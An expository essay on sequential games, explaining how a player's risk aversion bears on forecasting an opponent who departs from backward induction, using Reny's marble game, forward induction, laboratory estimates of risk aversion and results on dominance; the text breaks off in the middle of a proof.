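# Risk aversion and the reading of an opponent's departure from backward induction

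## Sequential games, unexpected moves and attitudes to risk

In a sequential game, the players move in turn, and each sees what the others have already done. Game theorists usually solve such a game by backward induction, working back from the last choice to the first and assuming at each point that every later choice will be rational. Real players sometimes depart from the moves this solution predicts. A player who sees an opponent do so has to guess what the opponent will do next. If the opponent's next choice is between a safe amount and a gamble, the guess can depend on how much risk the opponent seems willing to take.

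*What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* by Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues (2017) gives a small example in which two players, C and P, play for marbles. C moved first and could have ended the game with a safe payoff, but played on. P can now stop the game and keep 2 marbles, or pass the move back to C. If P passes, C chooses between a sure 3 and a gamble that brings C either 1 or 6. P gets 1 if C takes the sure 3, but can get 4 if C gambles. P should therefore pass if C is likely enough to gamble, and stop otherwise, so P must judge how likely that is for a player who has just turned down a safe payoff.

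If 1 and 6 are equally likely, the gamble averages 3.5, slightly more than the sure 3. C will take it if only the average matters to them, but may not if they are cautious. C's first move might be evidence of how cautious they are, or of something else, or it might not be evidence of anything.

### Trees, plans and backward induction

A game tree sets out every way a game can go. Bonanno (2014), in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction*, builds it from histories, which are sequences of moves. An unfinished history is a point where a player has to choose, and a finished one ends in a payoff for each player. The part of the example that begins with P's choice has three moves, because C's "gamble" depends on what P does next rather than on chance. If C declines the sure 3, P moves again and can either take 4 and leave C with 1, or accept less than 4 and leave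 C with 6.

A player's strategy is a complete plan that specifies a choice at every point where the player might have to move, including points that the plan prevents the game from reaching. P might have to move at two points, with two options at each, so P has four strategies. Two of them stop the game at P's first move and differ only in what P would have done at the second.

Backward induction starts at that last move, where P takes the 4 because the alternative gives P less, and C gets 1. One step earlier, C compares a sure 3 with the 1 that P will leave, and takes the 3, which gives P 1. At the start, P therefore compares 2 now with 1 later, and stops.

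P stops at the first of the three moves because of what C would do at the second, and C would do it because of what P would do at the third. Suppose P passes the move to C instead. C has then seen P do something the solution rules out, and has to decide whether to keep trusting that P will take the 4 at the end. Backward induction assumes that C does. Bonanno states the underlying condition exactly: at every date the player who moves is rational, believes that those who move later will be rational, believes that they will believe the same of those after them, and so on. The condition concerns only current and later moves, so a player's odd behaviour in the past doesn't affect it.

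People need not hold their beliefs that way. As Stalnaker (1998) puts it in *Belief revision in games*, the rationality of a choice depends on players' beliefs and on their policies for revising those beliefs when something surprises them. Two players can agree on every payoff and on how the game should go, and still disagree about what to think after an unexpected move.

C's attitude to risk matters here only if C is unsure what P will do. If C is certain that P will take the 4, the choice is between a sure 3 and a sure 1, and even a reckless C takes the 3. Ghosh and colleagues consider a P who concludes from the surprising first move that C is "confused", and who therefore assumes that C considers P's two possible last moves equally likely. P's forecast of C's next move then depends on whether C would rather have a sure 3 or an even chance of 1 or 6.

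### How economists describe caution

A lottery is a set of possible amounts with a probability attached to each. Expected-utility theory describes a person by a function u that assigns a number to every amount, and predicts that the person will prefer the lottery with the higher average u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this description fits anyone whose preferences are continuous and whose preference between two lotteries never reverses when both are mixed with the same third lottery. In the version of the theorem that Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) give in *Outside options and risk attitude*, the person's choices determine u except for its scale and zero point.

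The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that the person finds exactly as good. Someone whose certainty equivalent for a lottery lies below the lottery's average is averse to its risk. The most common way to put a number on this aversion is power utility:

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-r}}{1-r}$$

At r = 0, utility equals the amount, and the person cares only about the average amount. Positive values of r mean risk aversion, and negative values mean a taste for risk. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the natural logarithm replaces it. The reason is easier to see in the version that *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) uses, which subtracts 1 from the numerator. This changes no choice, but it makes the function approach ln x as r approaches 1. Amounts must be above zero because the logarithm falls to minus infinity as the amount approaches zero.

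Take r = 0.5, so that u(x) is twice the square root of x. The sure 3 has utility 3.46. The even gamble on 1 and 6 averages 2 and 4.90, which makes 3.45. The sure amount wins by a hair, and the certainty equivalent of the gamble is 2.97. Other values of r move this figure, and they also move the probability of getting 6 at which C would be indifferent:

| C's r | Certainty equivalent of an even gamble on 1 or 6 | Chance of 6 that makes the gamble as good as a sure 3 |
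|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 40% |
| 0.33 | 3.16 | 47% |
| 0.48 | 3.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2.97 | 51% |
| 1 | 2.45 | 61% |

The right-hand column shows that we cannot infer C's attitude to risk from C's moves alone. A C who gambles may be bold, or may be cautious but fairly sure that P will be kind at the end.

Ghosh and colleagues picked these amounts so that a "mildly" risk-averse C would be hard to predict, and the switch at r = 0.48 shows that they succeeded. They gave P a similar choice, between a sure 2 and an uncertain 1 or 4, and expected a mildly risk-averse P to get no clear guidance from the payoffs either. Under power utility, however, P's choice is less evenly balanced. If P thinks C is equally likely to take the 3 or to gamble, passing the move back is worth a sure 2.25 to a P with r = 0.5, and its value drops to 2 only at r = 1. For most plausible values of r, P's decision depends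 more on P's forecast of C's move than on P's own risk aversion.

We can compare people's risk aversion without using any particular formula. Under Yaari's standard definition (1969), Ann is more risk-averse than Bob if, whenever Ann likes a lottery at least as well as some sure amount, Bob does too, and whenever Ann strictly prefers the lottery, so does Bob. By Pratt's theorem (1964), this holds for expected-utility maximisers exactly when Ann's utility function is a strictly increasing, concave transformation of Bob's, in other words Bob's function bent further downwards. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) set out both the definition and the theorem in *The comparative statics of dominance*.

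An equivalent test uses three amounts and divides the utility gain from the middle amount to the top one by the gain from the bottom amount to the middle one. This ratio is never larger for the more risk-averse of two people. With amounts of 1, 3 and 6, the ratio is 1.5 at r = 0, about 0.98 at r = 0.5 and about 0.63 at r = 1. A person prefers an even gamble between the top and bottom amounts to a certain middle amount only when the ratio exceeds 1.

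For smooth functions of money, another version requires the index −u″/u′ to be at least as high for Ann at every amount. With power utility the index is r/x, so a person with a higher r is more risk-averse in Yaari's full sense, for every lottery. A single number, r, can therefore represent C's attitude to risk.

### What laboratories measure

Researchers usually measure risk aversion with a menu of ten choices from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Each row pairs a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, with a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person (r = 0) picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Even at these small stakes, about two-thirds of the 212 subjects picked the safer lottery more than four times. Holt and Laury's summary, quoted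 in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), puts risk aversion "around the 0.3-0.5 range".

Later and larger collections agree on the middle of the distribution. Filippin and Crosetto (2015), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, pooled replications of the menu with 5,237 subjects and found a baseline of r ≈ 0.36, which rose with the money at stake. The broadest survey, *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), combines 812 estimates from 166 papers and puts the mean for gains at 0.33, with a credible interval of 0.31 to 0.36. Those estimates come from models in which people also distort probabilities, so r measures only part of a person's caution. This hardly matters for an even gamble, because with the average distortion they report, a 50% chance of the better prize counts as about 49.5%, and C's gamble is still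 worth about 3.1 marbles.

So an average laboratory subject, unsure what P will do, would only just choose to gamble. This prediction is unreliable because the switching point of 0.48 falls inside the usual range, and the tests are too coarse to show which side of it a person is on. For example, someone who makes six safe choices on Holt and Laury's menu could have any r between 0.41 and 0.68.

Estimates also depend on the method of measurement, which Imai and colleagues found predicts them better than any other feature of a study. Crosetto's (2025) lecture slides, *Eliciting risk attitudes*, list estimates for men from five tasks. Three of these convert to r ≈ 0.57 on Holt and Laury's menu, 0.14 when subjects decide how much of a sum to invest, and −0.13 when they inflate a virtual balloon that may burst. C would take the sure 3 at the first value of r and gamble at the other two.

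The size of the stakes also affects the answer, but power utility does not allow for this. Under power utility, multiplying every amount by the same factor changes no choice, so it should not matter whether a marble is worth five cents or several euros. Yet when Holt and Laury multiplied their real payoffs by 20, 84 of the 150 subjects who faced the larger amounts became more cautious and 20 became less so. Estimates of risk aversion from outside the laboratory are higher still. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates from data on household consumption and, after correcting for publication bias, finds a mean of about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. If C were that risk-averse, C would readily take the 3.

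### Marbles or utilities

The discussion so far has treated the payoffs 3, 1 and 6 as numbers of marbles. Most theory treats payoffs as utilities instead. Holt and Laury observe that theorists tend to bypass risk aversion by making this assumption from the start. The numbers then already reflect C's attitude to risk. An even chance of 1 or 6 is worth 3.5, which is more than 3, so C will gamble if C thinks the two outcomes equally likely. P already knows C's attitude to risk, so P learns nothing about it from C's surprising first move.

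If the numbers are marbles or money, P knows what C can win but not how C values it or what C's attitude to risk is. The usual assumption that the game is common knowledge requires players to know each other's preferences. Bonanno acknowledges that this is demanding even when it covers only how an opponent ranks the outcomes, and more so when it includes the opponent's attitude to risk.

The backward-induction solution of the example depends only on how the players rank the payoffs. Each step compares one sure outcome with another, and any increasing utility function ranks 4 above 2 and 3 above 1, so P can work out the solution without knowing C's attitude to risk. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, therefore places backward induction in the first part of the textbook, which uses only the order of payoffs, and introduces their size later. Once C has departed from the solution and P begins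 to attribute doubts to C, the size of the payoffs also matters. Economists call the influence of payoff size, beyond order, a cardinal effect.

Whether payoffs are utilities or prizes also affects which plans are dominated. A dominated plan does worse than some alternative whatever the other player does, and that alternative may be a coin toss between two plans. Suppose one plan pays 3 regardless, a second pays 6 if the opponent goes left and 1 if right, and a third does the reverse. Tossing a coin between the second and third gives an average of 3.5 either way. If the numbers are utilities, the safe plan is dominated and no rational player follows it. If they are marbles and the player has r = 0.5, the coin toss is worth the same to them as a certain 2.97 marbles, so the safe plan is sensible. An observer who mistakes money for utility can therefore wrongly judge a cautious player irrational.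 Curello and colleagues prove in *The comparative statics of dominance* that making a player more risk-averse never removes a plan from the undominated set and may add some.

### Ways to read the surprise

P still has to decide what to make of C's first move.

The unexpected move may have been a slip. If so, it carries no information about later choices, and C will take the sure 3, as backward induction predicts.

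An unexpected move may be part of a rational plan. If C gave up a payoff larger than 3, playing on makes sense only if C is after the 6, so C will gamble. This reasoning is called forward induction, and extensive-form rationalizability formalizes it.

C may like risk, or be less averse to it than most people, and a player who has turned down one safe payoff may well turn down another.

C may have played on out of generosity, to give P a chance at more. This again suggests that C would choose the gamble, which can bring P 4, over the sure 3, which brings P only 1.

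Or C may be prone to error in general, so that one bad move makes another more likely and P cannot rely on C to choose well between the 3 and the gamble.

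## Reny's game: what a surprising first move reveals

How much P can read into C's first move depends on what C turned down, which the example has so far left open. The full game has four moves. C can end it at once (a) or play on (b). P can then stop (c) or pass (d). After a pass, C takes a sure amount (e) or gambles (f), and if C gambles, P makes the final choice, between g and h. Ghosh, Verbrugge and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-cultural differences in playing centipede-like games with surprising opponents*, give the payoffs in marbles:

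| How the game ends | C gets | P gets |
|---|---|---|
| C stops at once (a) | 4 | 1 |
| C plays on, P stops (b, c) | 1 | 2 |
| P passes, C takes the sure amount (b, d, e) | 3 | 1 |
| C gambles, P takes the 4 (b, d, f, g) | 1 | 4 |
| C gambles, P leaves C the 6 (b, d, f, h) | 6 | 3 |

This is Game 1, a variant of an example in Reny's *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria* (1992). Game 2 is the same except that C gets 2 instead of 4 by stopping at once. After b, P therefore faces the same choices and amounts in both games. If P should expect different things from C in the two games, the only possible reason is that C passed up 4 in one and 2 in the other.

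Backward induction gives the same answer for both. The solution of the last three moves showed that P would stop right after b, which leaves C with 1. C therefore stops at once, because 4 and 2 are both more than 1. If C plays b anyway, P should stop.

### Looking for a plan behind the move

Backward induction lets P forecast C's next move without explaining the previous one. Extensive-form rationalizability, which the economist David Pearce introduced in 1984, requires an explanation whenever one is available. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, restated it as a rule for revising beliefs. A player begins with a conjecture about the opponent's plan and keeps it until some move contradicts it. The player must then choose a new conjecture that fits the moves so far, drawn from the most demanding hypothesis about the opponent that is still tenable.

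These hypotheses are sets of plans. R(0) contains every plan. A plan belongs to R(1) if, at every point it can reach, it is a best choice given some belief about the opponent. It belongs to R(2) if it is a best choice for a player who believes that the opponent's plan is in R(1), as long as the opponent's moves are consistent with that belief. In general, a plan belongs to R(n) if it is a best choice for a player who believes, at each point of the game, that the opponent's plan is in the smallest earlier set containing a plan that could have led there. The sets shrink until no more plans can be eliminated.

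In the four-move game, C's plans come down to three: stopping (a), playing on to take the 3 (b;e) and playing on to gamble (b;f). P can stop (c), pass and then take the 4 (d;g), or pass and then leave C the 6 (d;h). The surviving plans are:

| Set | Game 1, C | Game 1, P | Game 2, C | Game 2, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(0) | a, b;e, b;f | c, d;g, d;h | a, b;e, b;f | c, d;g, d;h |
| R(1) | a, b;f | c, d;g | a, b;e, b;f | c, d;g |
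| R(2) | a | d;g | a, b;e | c, d;g |
| R(3) | a | d;g | a, b;e | c |
| R(4) | a | d;g | a | c |

In Game 1, we can eliminate b;e immediately because it gives C at most 3, while stopping gives C 4. We can also eliminate P's d;h because it gives up a marble at the last move. The plan b;f survives because it is the best choice for a C who is confident enough that P will play d;h.

The only remaining plan of C's that contains b is now b;f, so when P sees b, P expects C to gamble and passes, intending to take the 4. C considers P's remaining plans, c and d;g. Both would give C just 1 after b;f, so C stops at once. From then on, none of C's surviving plans contains b, and if P sees b, P has to go back to R(1), where b;f is still the only explanation. P therefore replies to b by passing, the opposite of what backward induction recommends.

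Under this explanation, C is rational but mistaken about P's intentions. No one would give up 4 for the gamble without expecting P to leave C the 6, and P does not intend to do that. Battigalli describes P as attributing to C the "less irrational" of the plans that fit the move.

Game 2 takes longer to solve and ends differently. The plan b;e survives the first round, because a C who gives up 2 may be hoping that P will pass and that C can then take the 3. The plan b;f is eliminated next, because a C who expects P to take the 4 at the end would get only 1 from it. So when P sees b, P concludes that C wants the 3, and P stops. C foresees this and never plays b. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, derived the same contrast for an earlier set of payoffs.

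None of these steps depends on C's attitude to risk. Each compares sure amounts, because the beliefs that decide it are certainties. Battigalli proved that in a class of games where players see every earlier move, what players know about each other's attitudes to risk affects neither the solution nor the reasoning that leads to it. The class includes all games shaped like this one, but the result does not hold for every game where players see every earlier move. Faruk Gul and Reny supplied a three-player counterexample, in which a coin toss between two plans does better than a safe plan although neither plan does so alone.

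### Why the game still ends in the same place

The two methods differ on what P should do after b, but both have C stop at once. Battigalli proved that extensive-form rationalizability and backward induction lead to the same ending in every game that has no chance moves and no relevant ties, and in which players see all earlier moves.

A tie is relevant if a player gets the same payoff from two endings and has to choose between them, or between paths leading to them. Game 1 contains equal payoffs that are not relevant ties. C gets 1 whether P stops or takes the 4, but P chooses between those endings, and P gets 2 from one and 4 from the other. P gets 1 whether C stops at once or takes the 3, but C chooses between those.

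The condition is necessary. Suppose P would get 4 from either g or h. P is then indifferent at the last move, and backward induction permits every course of play. Extensive-form rationalizability still rules out the one in which P stops right after b, because C would play b only in order to gamble. With ties, then, extensive-form rationalizability can allow fewer endings than backward induction does. Ghosh and colleagues credit this example to Jing Chen and Silvio Micali.

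Battigalli's proof uses a technical theorem about stable sets of equilibria, and he knew of no more intuitive proof. In Game 1, though, it is easy to see why his result holds. The two methods give P different replies to b, but C gets 1 from b;f either way and can get no more than 3 from b;e. P's reply therefore makes no difference to C's first move, and the result, which describes where the game ends when nobody does anything surprising, cannot help anyone decide between the two replies.

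### Whether belief in rationality survives a deviation

Suppose that C plays b in Game 1, and that both players care only about their own marbles. P can then believe that C is rational or that C trusts P to be rational, but not both. A rational C would give up 4 marbles only if C expected P to play h, which a rational P would not do.

P can explain C's move more easily in Game 2. C may be rational, trust P to take the 4 at the end, and have played b in the hope of collecting 3. But P cannot also suppose that C expected P to realize all this, because C would then have expected P to stop.

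Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, examined a particular game in which players see all earlier moves, and showed that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of that game. Common belief in rationality means that everyone believes the players are rational, believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Reny's 1992 paper had started from the difficulty of justifying "sequentially rational" behaviour (a best choice at every point) at points that players reach only by violating it. He proposed a weaker standard of rationality and recovered the backward-induction ending by adding restrictions on players' beliefs.

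The economist Ken Binmore had raised the objection in 1987. He restates it in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, arguing that rational players stay on the predicted path because of what they think would happen if they left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when deciding how to respond. In *Grappling With the Centipede*, the philosopher Rabinowicz (1998) separates two assumptions in the backward induction argument. Players must expect rational choices at every point the game could reach, and they must expect everyone to keep that confidence even at points that only irrational play could reach. A long run of odd moves could undermine either assumption.

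Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game where they see all earlier moves, the game reaches the backward-induction ending. According to Binmore, Aumann insists that the theorem implies nothing about what players would do off the predicted path. Binmore replies that the theorem then can't show that staying on the path is rational either, because judging a move means considering what the alternatives would have led to.

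Game 2 shows why this reply is strong. C should take the 2 only if P is likely enough to stop after b. If C is risk-neutral and thinks P is more than 50% likely to pass, C does better to play on and then take the 3. P might well pass if P expected C to stop and misreads b as a sign that C is after the 6, and C can profit from that mistake. Both players then choose rationally throughout, and each may have started out sure that the other was rational, sure that the other was sure, and so on. Reny describes this possibility, in which rationality is common belief at the start and a player still has good reason to depart from backward induction. The survey chapter *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits both Reny and Elchanan Ben-Porath with showing that common certainty of rationality does not imply backward induction.

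In Game 1 the same trick would get C 3 marbles instead of 4, so Binmore's objection hardly applies to C's first move there. If C is rational and merely trusts P to take the 4 at the end, C stops, however P would interpret b. In Game 2, C may play b as a ruse to get P to pass. P has less reason to suspect this in Game 1, where the ruse would leave C a marble worse off even if it worked.

Stalnaker proved, in apparent contradiction to Aumann's theorem, that common knowledge of rationality need not lead to backward induction. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, built a model in which both theorems are true. The dispute is over how to interpret the conditional "if a player were to reach this point, the player would choose rationally there." One can judge the imagined choice by the player's current beliefs or by the beliefs the player would have after the surprise.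 A P who is actually looking at b has already been surprised, so only the second kind of belief is available. At least one of the assumptions of Aumann's theorem has failed, and P has to decide which.

### Treating the deviation as a mistake

Later theorists justified backward induction with a new assumption that a surprising move can't contradict. Players believe that everyone will choose rationally from now on, whatever anyone has done before. Bonanno's condition from the previous section is one version of this assumption.

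Catonini and Penta (2022), in *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, developed a solution method of this kind called backwards rationalizability. Like Pearce's method, it removes plans in rounds, but it differs in what P may believe after b. Under extensive-form rationalizability, P has to find one sensible plan that contains both b and C's next move. Under backwards rationalizability, C's next move only has to be sensible in the rest of the game, even if no sensible plan combines it with b. P can therefore expect b followed by e in Game 1, although that plan makes no sense as a whole, by supposing that C meant to stop, played b by mistake, and will now take the 3.

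Catonini and Penta prove that the method's predictions after any point in a game match its predictions for a new game that starts there. The 4 and the 2 therefore don't affect the prediction, and P stops in both games. The method also covers opponents who have private characteristics, which could include an attitude to risk. A mistake need not reveal anything about the person who made it, so P may hold any belief about those characteristics after an unexpected move. Which belief P holds makes no difference in Game 1, because a C who is sure that P will take the 4 prefers the 3 at every level of risk aversion.

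So backward and forward induction each have a consistent interpretation after b, and they imply opposite responses for P. Logic alone doesn't settle which one fits a particular C. Reading b as a mistake is natural when moves are easy to get wrong, but strained when C could plainly see a sure 4 and had time to think.

### How confident C had to be

Both methods avoid the question of risk by making the beliefs that matter certain. Real players are more likely to have partial confidence, and then the size of the payoffs matters. At the start, the plan b;f is a lottery with two prizes. C gets 6 if P passes and later plays h. In every other case C gets 1, because that is C's payoff both when P stops and when P takes the 4. With the power utility function u introduced earlier, the chance of 6 that makes this lottery as good as a sure amount x is

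$$p^*(x) = \frac{u(x)-u(1)}{u(6)-u(1)}$$

At r = 0.5, for example, utility is proportional to the square root of the payoff, so a player needs a chance of (2 − 1)/(2.45 − 1), or 69%, to give up 4.

| C's r | Chance of 6 needed to give up 4 | To give up 3 | To give up 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 51% | 29% |
| 1 | 77% | 61% | 39% |

C's choice between a and b depends on the chance that P will pass and then play h. By the time C chooses between e and f, P has already passed, so only h is uncertain. If C initially thought there was an 80% chance that P would pass, a risk-neutral C who gave up 4 for the gamble must have put the chance of h after a pass at 75% or more. The minimum rises to 86% at r = 0.5 and 97% at r = 1.

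These beliefs are demanding, because C has to be fairly sure that P would play h even though P loses a marble by doing so. They are not absurd, since h gains C five marbles and a considerate P might choose it.

### What giving up the 4 implies

The table contains a simple consequence for P's forecast. The argument for it does not come from any of the papers cited here; it follows from the payoffs. Let q be the chance that C gives to P's passing, and p the chance that C gives to h once P has passed. If C rationally gave up 4 to pursue the gamble, then

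$$qp\,u(6) + (1-qp)\,u(1) \ge u(4)$$

After P passes, the first source of risk has gone, and C's chance of getting 6 is p, which is at least as large as qp. Hence

$$p\,u(6) + (1-p)\,u(1) \ge u(4) > u(3)$$

and C gambles. In words, anyone who prefers the gamble to 4 marbles also prefers it to 3. The result needs no formula for u and no value of r. It requires only that C likes more marbles better than fewer. Nor can C have played b in order to take the 3, since C had 4 for the taking.

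A cautious C is just as predictable as a bold one. A cautious person who has given up 4 must have been more confident of getting the 6 than a bold person would have needed to be. At the next choice, that confidence makes the gamble more attractive than the safe 3, even to someone who dislikes risk.

One condition is that C's belief about P's last move stays the same. Battigalli's rule for revising beliefs guarantees this, because players keep a conjecture until a move contradicts it, and C expected P to pass. C may learn something about P from the pass, but p already accounts for that because it is the probability of h given that P passes.

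The argument also holds for most kinds of generosity. P gets 1 marble whether C stops at once or takes the 3 later, so concern for P gives C no reason to prefer the later ending. The exception is a C who would willingly give up three marbles so that P gets one more, and who played b hoping that P would stop immediately. In their 2017 paper, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that P may see b as a first step towards cooperation. The players get 9 marbles in total if both play on to the end and 5 if C stops at once, but a C who plays b with that aim is also gambling.

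Playing b is some evidence that C is bold. Suppose for illustration that P has no idea how likely C thinks d followed by h is, and treats every figure from 0 to 100% as equally probable for both cautious and bold opponents. A bold C (r = 0) then gives up the 4 with probability 40%, and a cautious C (r = 1) with probability 23%. If P thought the two types equally common before, P should now think the bold one about 1.8 times as likely. P's forecast doesn't depend on this update, because both types go on to gamble.

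### When C gave up only 2

In Game 2 the argument fails at its last step, because P can know that C prefers the gamble to 2 marbles without knowing whether C prefers it to 3. C may not even have wanted the gamble, since playing on to take the 3 is now a sensible plan. A risk-neutral C would follow that plan if P were at least 50% likely to pass. The required chance rises to 57% at r = 0.5 and 63% at r = 1.

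Suppose two people in C's position both think P will pass with probability 80% and will then play h with probability 50%. One is risk-neutral and the other has r = 0.5. Both should give up the 2. After P passes, the risk-neutral player values the gamble at 3.5 marbles and takes it, while the other values it at 2.97 and takes the 3. Their second choices differ only because their attitudes to risk differ.

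In Game 2, presumed risk aversion can decide P's forecast when P thinks C is rational but P is unsure whether C trusts P to take the 4. If P assumes that C does trust P, as extensive-form rationalizability requires here, then P predicts that C will take the 3 at any r. In Game 1, risk aversion doesn't affect the forecast even under the same uncertainty, because a rational C who trusted P to take the 4 would not have played b.

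### A forecast that leaves out the forgone payoff

P may also conclude that C is "confused" and thinks g and h are equally likely, a possibility Ghosh and colleagues considered. With that belief, C gambles only if r is below about 0.48.

This forecast uses only the figures 3, 1 and 6, so it would be the same if C had given up 2 marbles or nothing instead of 4, or if the game had begun with P's first move. This is a problem in Game 1, because at even odds the gamble is worth 3.5 marbles to a risk-neutral C and less to a cautious one, so neither would have given up 4 for it. Even if P were certain to pass, only a C with r below about −0.56 would have done so, which is a much stronger taste for risk than the −0.13 measured in the balloon task. Almost anyone who holds the belief that P attributes to C would therefore have stopped at the first move.

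The even-odds case worked well when Ghosh and colleagues chose the payoffs for an experiment, but it needs further support as a forecast of what C will do in Game 1.

The 4 is a sunk cost for C, who can't get it back and, if sensible, ignores it when choosing between e and f. That doesn't justify P in ignoring it, because P is trying to work out what C believes, and the fact that C turned down 4 is evidence of that. Ghosh and colleagues draw the same contrast in the 2016 paper, between the risk aversion that P attributes to C in the rest of the game and the "sunk outside option" that C has already forgone.

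P has good reason to disregard the 4 only if C's play of b is a poor guide to C's next choice. C may have played b by a slip of the hand, for example. But a slip alone does not produce even odds, because if C otherwise reasons well, C expects P to take the 4 and therefore takes the 3, as in backwards rationalizability. To get even odds, P must also assume that C has no idea what P will do at the end.

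C may also have played b without looking past the next move, and only now be starting to think about g and h. C's belief at this point need not reach 60%, or any other figure, because C never weighed it against the 4. Or C may have been confident at first and then become less so. P's pass gives C no reason for that, but people do have second thoughts without new evidence. C's attitude to risk could also change, since someone who is happy to plan a gamble may become careful when it is time to take it. In all these cases r matters again, and P is right to ask how cautious C is.

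### P's own decision

P has to turn these possibilities into a choice between 2 marbles now and a lottery on 1 or 4. P gets 4 if C gambles, assuming that P then takes it, and 1 if C takes the 3. The chance of f at which P should pass depends on P's own risk aversion:

$$\frac{u(2)-u(1)}{u(4)-u(1)}$$

This comes to 33% at r = 0, 41% at r = 0.5 and 50% at r = 1. At all three values, P passes if certain that C gave up the 4 deliberately, since P then expects f, and stops if certain that it was a slip by an otherwise careful player.

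Most people would be certain of neither. Suppose P's r is 0.5, and after b in Game 1 P sees a 20% chance that C is deliberately after the 6, a 40% chance that C slipped and will take the 3, and a 40% chance that C is confused and sees even odds. To pass, P needs the chance of f to be at least about 41%. The deliberate C contributes 20 percentage points, so the confused C must contribute about 21 of a possible 40. P should therefore pass if more than about 54% of such confused opponents have r below 0.48, and stop otherwise. The answer here depends on how cautious P thinks other people are, and the laboratory estimates are too close to 0.48 for P to be confident about that.

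With other weights it has no influence. If P puts the chance of a deliberate move at 45%, passing is justified even if every confused opponent would play safe. If P puts the chance of a slip at 60%, the chance of f cannot exceed 40%, and P should stop even if every confused opponent would gamble. In Game 2, P cannot be certain that an opponent who moved deliberately will gamble, because a C who deliberately gave up 2 may be after the 3.

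## Games in which risk attitudes are unknown

P can solve Reny's game by either standard method without knowing C's attitude to risk. In many other games, whether a choice is sensible depends on how much risk the player will accept. An observer who doesn't know that can still ask which choices make no sense at any level of risk aversion.

### What an observer can rule out

Suppose C and P choose at the same moment. P goes left or right, and C picks one of three actions, which pay C these amounts:

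| C's action | P goes left | P goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |

If C also had a fourth action that paid 2 whatever P did, it would beat the safe action in both columns, and nobody who prefers more marbles to fewer would play safe, whatever their attitude to risk. Tilman Börgers based a notion of rational play on such comparisons in 1993. According to *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021), he assumed that the players' rankings of the outcomes are common knowledge, but not how strongly anyone prefers one outcome to another. When all the payoffs differ, an observer who knows only the rankings can rule out an action if and only if a single alternative beats it in every case.

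Without the fourth action, neither A nor B beats the safe action in both columns, but a coin toss between them might. The toss gives C an even chance of 4 or 0 whether P goes left or right. At r = 0 that is worth 2, so the toss dominates the safe action, which gives a sure 1.5. No belief makes the safe action best at r = 0 either, because C must think left or right at least 50% likely, and so either A or B averages at least 2.

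At r = 0.5, the coin toss averages 1 on the square-root scale and the sure 1.5 gives 1.22. A biased coin does no better, because favouring A makes the toss worse when P goes right. The safe action is now C's best choice whenever C puts the chance of left between 39% and 61%. It starts to beat the coin toss at r ≈ 0.29, just below the laboratory average of 0.33.

An observer who can set no upper limit on C's risk aversion can rely only on comparisons between single actions. If no single alternative beats an action in every case, then each alternative pays less than the action in some case. Any mixture of n alternatives gives at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more, so in some case the mixture has at least a 1/n chance of paying less than the action. A sufficiently cautious person will then refuse the mixture, whatever else it offers.

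### More caution, more defensible choices

An action is rationalizable in a simultaneous-move game if it survives repeated elimination of actions that are not best replies to any belief about the opponent's surviving actions. In *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, Weinstein (2016) held players' rankings of sure outcomes fixed and varied their attitudes to risk. He proved that the rationalizable set never shrinks as players become more risk-averse and never grows as they become more risk-loving. The set has an upper bound under extreme risk aversion and a lower bound under extreme love of risk.

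Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) independently reached the same result in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* and allowed for infinitely many actions. The result holds even though caution makes A and B less attractive, because greater caution narrows the range of beliefs that justify a risky action but never eliminates it. To choose A, C must think left at least 50% likely at r = 0, 61% at r = 0.5 and 91% at r = 0.9. But a C who is certain that P will go left bears no risk by choosing A, so some belief always supports it.

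The argument requires that C can be certain of P's move. If C could never be more than 90% sure of it, no belief would support A or B when r is above about 0.89.

The argument extends from single choices to whole games by induction. Once risk aversion makes more of one player's actions defensible, the opponent has more actions to consider and therefore more possible beliefs. Those beliefs can justify further actions, and the same reasoning repeats in every round.

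P can rule out actions knowing only an upper bound on C's r, because any action that P can exclude at r = 0.25 is also excluded at every lower value. P can therefore discard the safe action if P is sure that C's r is at most 0.25, but not if P thinks it might be 0.33.

P cannot tell from any of this which defensible action a more cautious C will take. *Playing it Safe* (2023) defines one action as safer than another if a person who prefers it would still prefer it after any increase in risk aversion, whatever the person believes. Under Yaari's definition, a sure amount is always safer than a gamble in this sense.

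### The exact conditions

Curello and colleagues identified the changes to a person's payoffs that cannot make an undominated action dominated in any finite problem. Apart from some degenerate changes that make payoffs constant, these changes apply an increasing, concave function to the payoffs separately for each thing the opponent might do. By Pratt's theorem, this makes the person at least as risk-averse as before, whatever the opponent does. The functions may differ, so C could become much more cautious about payoffs when P goes left and only slightly more when P goes right. To guarantee that the undominated set never grows, the functions must be strictly increasing and convex instead.

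It takes only a few lines to see why concavity is enough. Let U(x, s) be the original payoff from action x in case s, and φ the concave function for that case. Suppose that after the change a mixture, which plays each action y with probability p(y), dominates x. Then in every case

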